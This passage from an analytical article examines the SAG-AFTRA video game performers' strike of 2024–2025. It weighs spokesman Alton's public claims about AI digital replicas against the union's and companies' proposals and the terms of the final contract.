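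The companies also wanted AI protections to apply only when a performer was identifiable in the result. A stunt performer inside a Spider-Man costume, for example, usually isn't identifiable. In a March 2025 chart comparing the two sides' proposals, SAG-AFTRA (2025) suggested instead using contracts and other business records to establish whose performance a replica came from, as its animation contract already did.

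The companies had a practical difficulty with this because studios usually blend the movements of several people. They told the union that they lose track of performances during development, except for voices and cinematics (scripted scenes that play like a film), according to SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025). In March the union had proposed that a company that didn't track movement could pay five times scale for each session and then use the material in any game, including for AI. Companies with no plans for AI could apply to pay less. This would have solved the tracking problem, but the price gave studios a good reason to keep objecting.

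Simple movement work is also a way into the profession. Seth Allyn Austin told Aftermath that Insomniac had hired him to do flips for Spider-Man and then discovered he could act. He said the next generation of performers wouldn't get the same chance without such jobs. In 2023, Alton had made a similar prediction about beginners' voice parts.

### Alton's case in the summer of 2024

At a press conference on 25 July, the day before the strike, Alton said that the companies' offer was "a lot less than what we've achieved in any other contract". LAist also quoted him as saying it had so many holes that it put performers' existence in jeopardy. The comparison is fair on the main dispute, since the animation contract accepted business records as proof of identity and the game companies would not. But "a lot less" is hard to measure, and some actors thought the AI terms in the film and television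 deal didn't go far enough.

In del Barco's NPR report *Video game performers launch strike over compensation and AI*, Alton called performers "the canary in the coal mine" for a technology that would affect the whole world. In the other NPR broadcast, he said the union was setting a precedent for how employers everywhere would treat their workers. Employers could give workers AI as a tool, he said, or executives could use it to remove those workers. The companies replied that they had offered meaningful AI protections and that the union had walked away when the two sides were close to a deal.

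At the Burbank picket on 1 August, Alton told Aftermath that if performers failed to win protection, the precedent would prevent anyone else from winning it, and he mentioned nursing as another occupation at risk. This claim was too strong. Film, television and animation performers already had AI terms in their contracts, and California passed two laws on digital replicas that September, while the game companies were still holding out. A defeat would have made later negotiations harder, particularly for performers, but it wouldn't have bound employers in other industries, such as hospitals. Alton was more hopeful about workers' willingness to organize. He pointed to new unions at Bethesda and in parts of Blizzard as a sign that people had learned to stand together and withhold their work.

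He told F Newsmagazine that month that the companies had dragged out the talks for almost two years, leaving performers without a raise during record inflation. He also warned that the theft of actors' earlier work would lead to "subpar and unoriginal" performances. This warning doesn't fit easily with the one about jobs, since a studio has less reason to replace actors with something worse. The studio would have to consider the result good enough for the part, which seems more likely for a guard than for a lead.

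Alton thought the 2023 film and television strike had helped, because many members had never been on strike before and learned from it how much power they had. Game work is often remote, so pickets were rarer this time, and he urged supporters to use social media instead. In their university lecture that December, he and Elmaleh discussed their experiences of the strike and AI's effect on their careers, according to SAG-AFTRA.

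### Going public in March 2025

At the Game Developers Conference in March 2025, Alton told a reporter that the union usually accepts a press blackout so that neither side tries to win the argument outside the negotiations (Aftermath, *SAG-AFTRA Performers ‘Optimistic’ Despite Games Like Genshin Impact Replacing Striking Voice Actors*). He conceded that publishing the union's comparison chart on 11 March was a risk, but said members had no other choice after the companies had in effect stonewalled them. He wanted the public to see that the union's terms were reasonable, and complained that the negotiators kept hearing "No" without hearing why.

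The companies disputed the union's account. Their representative told Aftermath that they had offered raises of over 15%, better health and safety protections, "industry-leading" terms for digital replicas, and extra pay when a studio used a performance in another game.

The chart gives both sides' contract language and the union's explanations, so readers can check some of the claims. Elmaleh and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, had said the companies wanted to use all past performances without any of the new protections. The companies' text does limit the protections to work recorded after the contract took effect. They also said the companies refused to tell performers what they had done with a replica. That was an overstatement, because the companies had offered "commercially reasonable efforts" to provide information on request, though the union said the companies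 couldn't give an example of such efforts.

Alton's best evidence that the terms were workable was that other companies had accepted them. In March, Aftermath reported that over 170 games were under interim agreements, while in June NPR (2025) reported a lower figure of more than 120 games from 49 companies. Alton had worked on one of these games, *DC: Dark Legion*. Another studio made it under license from Warner Bros. while the Warner games division was refusing the union's terms. "It's evidence that anyone can sign this," he said.

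The terms were demanding. SAG-AFTRA's *Interim Interactive Media Agreement* defined a digital replica as any digital version of a performance that could generate new material, even if the performer was unrecognizable. A company also had to notify the union before using generative AI to replace human work. But each agreement covered a single game, without its later expansions, and the main contract would replace it once ratified by union members. A studio with no plans for replicas gave up very little by signing. The agreements show that companies could make games on these terms, but Alton needed to show that this was also true for a publisher that wanted to use AI across many games for years.

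Pay wasn't what kept the large companies from signing. The interim agreement raised minimum rates by 7% and then by 7.64%, which compounds to 15.17%. The companies were offering over 15% in March, and the final contract's first raise was also 15.17%.

Alton also brought up Sony, which had internally tested an AI-powered version of Aloy, the main character of its Horizon games. He said companies had told the negotiators "Oh, we're not doing that", and here was a company doing it. He didn't ask Sony to stop, but said that getting an actor's consent, paying fairly and being transparent wouldn't break the company. Sony wasn't one of the ten companies, although it owned Insomniac, which was. Its test therefore doesn't prove that anyone at the talks had lied, but it made such characters harder to treat as hypothetical. According to the union's chart, the companies had offered nothing for visual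 performances that AI generates during play and wouldn't acknowledge that use in the talks.

By then performers were losing work because of the strike. One actor in *Genshin Impact* and two in *Zenless Zone Zero* lost their roles to replacements that month. Alton was encouraged that the actors in *Zenless Zone Zero* had stopped work even though it was a non-union game. "This is not a union fight; it's an actors' fight," he said. He expected fans to reject games with missing voices and the companies to respond. The replacements suggest that a publisher could also respond by hiring other actors. In May some voice actors called on the union to end the strike, saying that large companies were looking for actors outside the United States.

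### The final terms

The companies made what they called their last, best and final offer in May, and the two sides reached a deal in June. In the table below, the March proposals come from the union's chart. The terms of the finished contract come from the law firms Frankfurt Kurnit (*Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*) and Davis+Gilbert (*SAG-AFTRA’s New Video Game Agreement*, 2025), and from Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech* (2025) and GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. "Live dialogue" in the table means lines that a replica generates while someone is playing.

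| Subject | Union, March 2025 | Companies, March 2025 | Final contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a replica | Business records can identify the performer | Performer is "objectively identifiable" in the result | Performer is "objectively identifiable" in the result |
| Consent | For each game, including pre-production | For each game, except pre-production in a franchise the performer has worked on | As the companies proposed, but a performer can also consent to a whole franchise in advance |
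| Replica's recorded lines | Scale per 300 lines | Scale per 300 lines | Scale per 300 lines |
| Live dialogue | At least 5 times scale per year | At least 5 times scale, once | At least 7.5 times scale |
| Usage report | Lines or shots used, on release | Information on request, within reason | Characters and pay calculation, within 90 days of release |
| During a strike | Consent suspended | Consent suspended for struck games, but not for live dialogue already in a game | Performers can suspend consent, but not for live dialogue already in a game |
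| Ordinary editing and animation tools | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Consent must be in writing, with a separate signature and a reasonably specific description of the use. For instance, a company must tell the performer whether a replica will produce live dialogue and whether the part involves profanity or slurs. Companies don't need consent for noise reduction, pitch adjustment or traditional character animation. The union and the companies had agreed on that exemption by March, which would let studios keep using software they already relied on.

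The union made its clearest gain on older recordings. By 2 May the companies had agreed that a replica made from any work under the IMA would count, no matter when the performer recorded it. They had also wanted to pay at least six times scale for three years of unlimited use of a replica in a game. The union objected that companies would offer this only to performers whose replicas they expected to use for more than six sessions' worth of work. Someone who would otherwise have worked 40 sessions on a game could lose most of that income. The companies dropped the proposal in their last offer.

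A separate category covers replicas that a company makes from material outside the IMA, such as a podcast interview, or by typing a performer's name into a generative system. According to Davis+Gilbert, these normally require consent too, but the contract sets no minimum pay for them unless they produce live dialogue. An established lead can probably negotiate good pay, but a lesser-known actor may have to accept what the company offers.

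The union gave up annual payments for live dialogue. Its March proposal would have paid a performer at least 50 times scale for a game that stayed in service for ten years. The minimum under the contract is 7.5 times scale, apparently paid once. By May, the union had accepted that switching the function off might be too difficult and costly for the companies. Slator reported that performers can't withdraw a replica from a game's live dialogue during a strike once the company has built it in, so the game could keep generating new lines for a character while the actor was on strike.

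The usage reports are a compromise as well. Interim agreements required a list of shots or a copy of the replica's lines, which a performer could compare with the use they had agreed to. Under the final contract, the company reports which characters used the replica and how it calculated the pay. A performer can check the pay calculation, but might have to play the game to find out which lines the replica was used for.

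### What movement performers got

Movement performers did not get the general right of consent the union had demanded for them. The contract covers a visual replica only if it is identifiable as a specific performer and the studio uses it for new scripted cinematic content. An actor whose scanned face appears in a story scene could meet both conditions. Norris's creature, crawling up a wall during ordinary play, would probably meet neither. Davis+Gilbert conclude that a company appears to be exempt if it uses AI and a performer's likeness to make something in which the performer isn't "objectively identifiable". They add that the contract doesn't clearly define that phrase, so the union may still contest particular cases.

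The union had conceded the point in its 2 May counterproposal by accepting objective identifiability. Linsay Rousseau, a member of its committee, had told F Newsmagazine the previous August that the union would refuse any contract that didn't protect all its members. The union didn't count movement performers' votes separately, so the final vote doesn't show whether they were content with the result.

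They did get a new "secondary performance payment", due when a company reuses a visual performance in another game, GamesBeat reported. In the union's May draft, it was 125% of scale for each session if the company paid within 90 days and 135% if it paid later, far less than the five times scale the union had asked for in March. The payment also covered using the performance to generate new material. The union described it as a permanent buyout meant to help keep AI from fully displacing performance capture actors. If the final version kept those terms, a movement performer gets paid once and can't refuse the later uses. The contract also adds rest periods for on-camera performers and requires someone with medical training to be available for dangerous work.

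The union gave up more on synthetic performers. In March it said it wasn't trying to restrict AI characters with no verifiable connection to a real performer, and asked only for a list of them after each game to measure the effect on hiring. Its May counterproposal dropped the list, and neither law firm mentions one in the final contract. At Burbank, Alton had said the union wanted protection against "synthetic performances to replace us". The contract provides that protection when the result is identifiable as a particular performer, but a studio can apparently still give every shopkeeper in a game a synthetic voice that isn't identifiable as anyone's.

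Alton would have had a vote on the deal as a member of the negotiating committee, but he seems to have made no public comment on the contract, or on AI in general, since members ratified it. In July 2025, Decrypt printed his remark about setting a precedent, but he had made it at the start of the strike, before most of these concessions.
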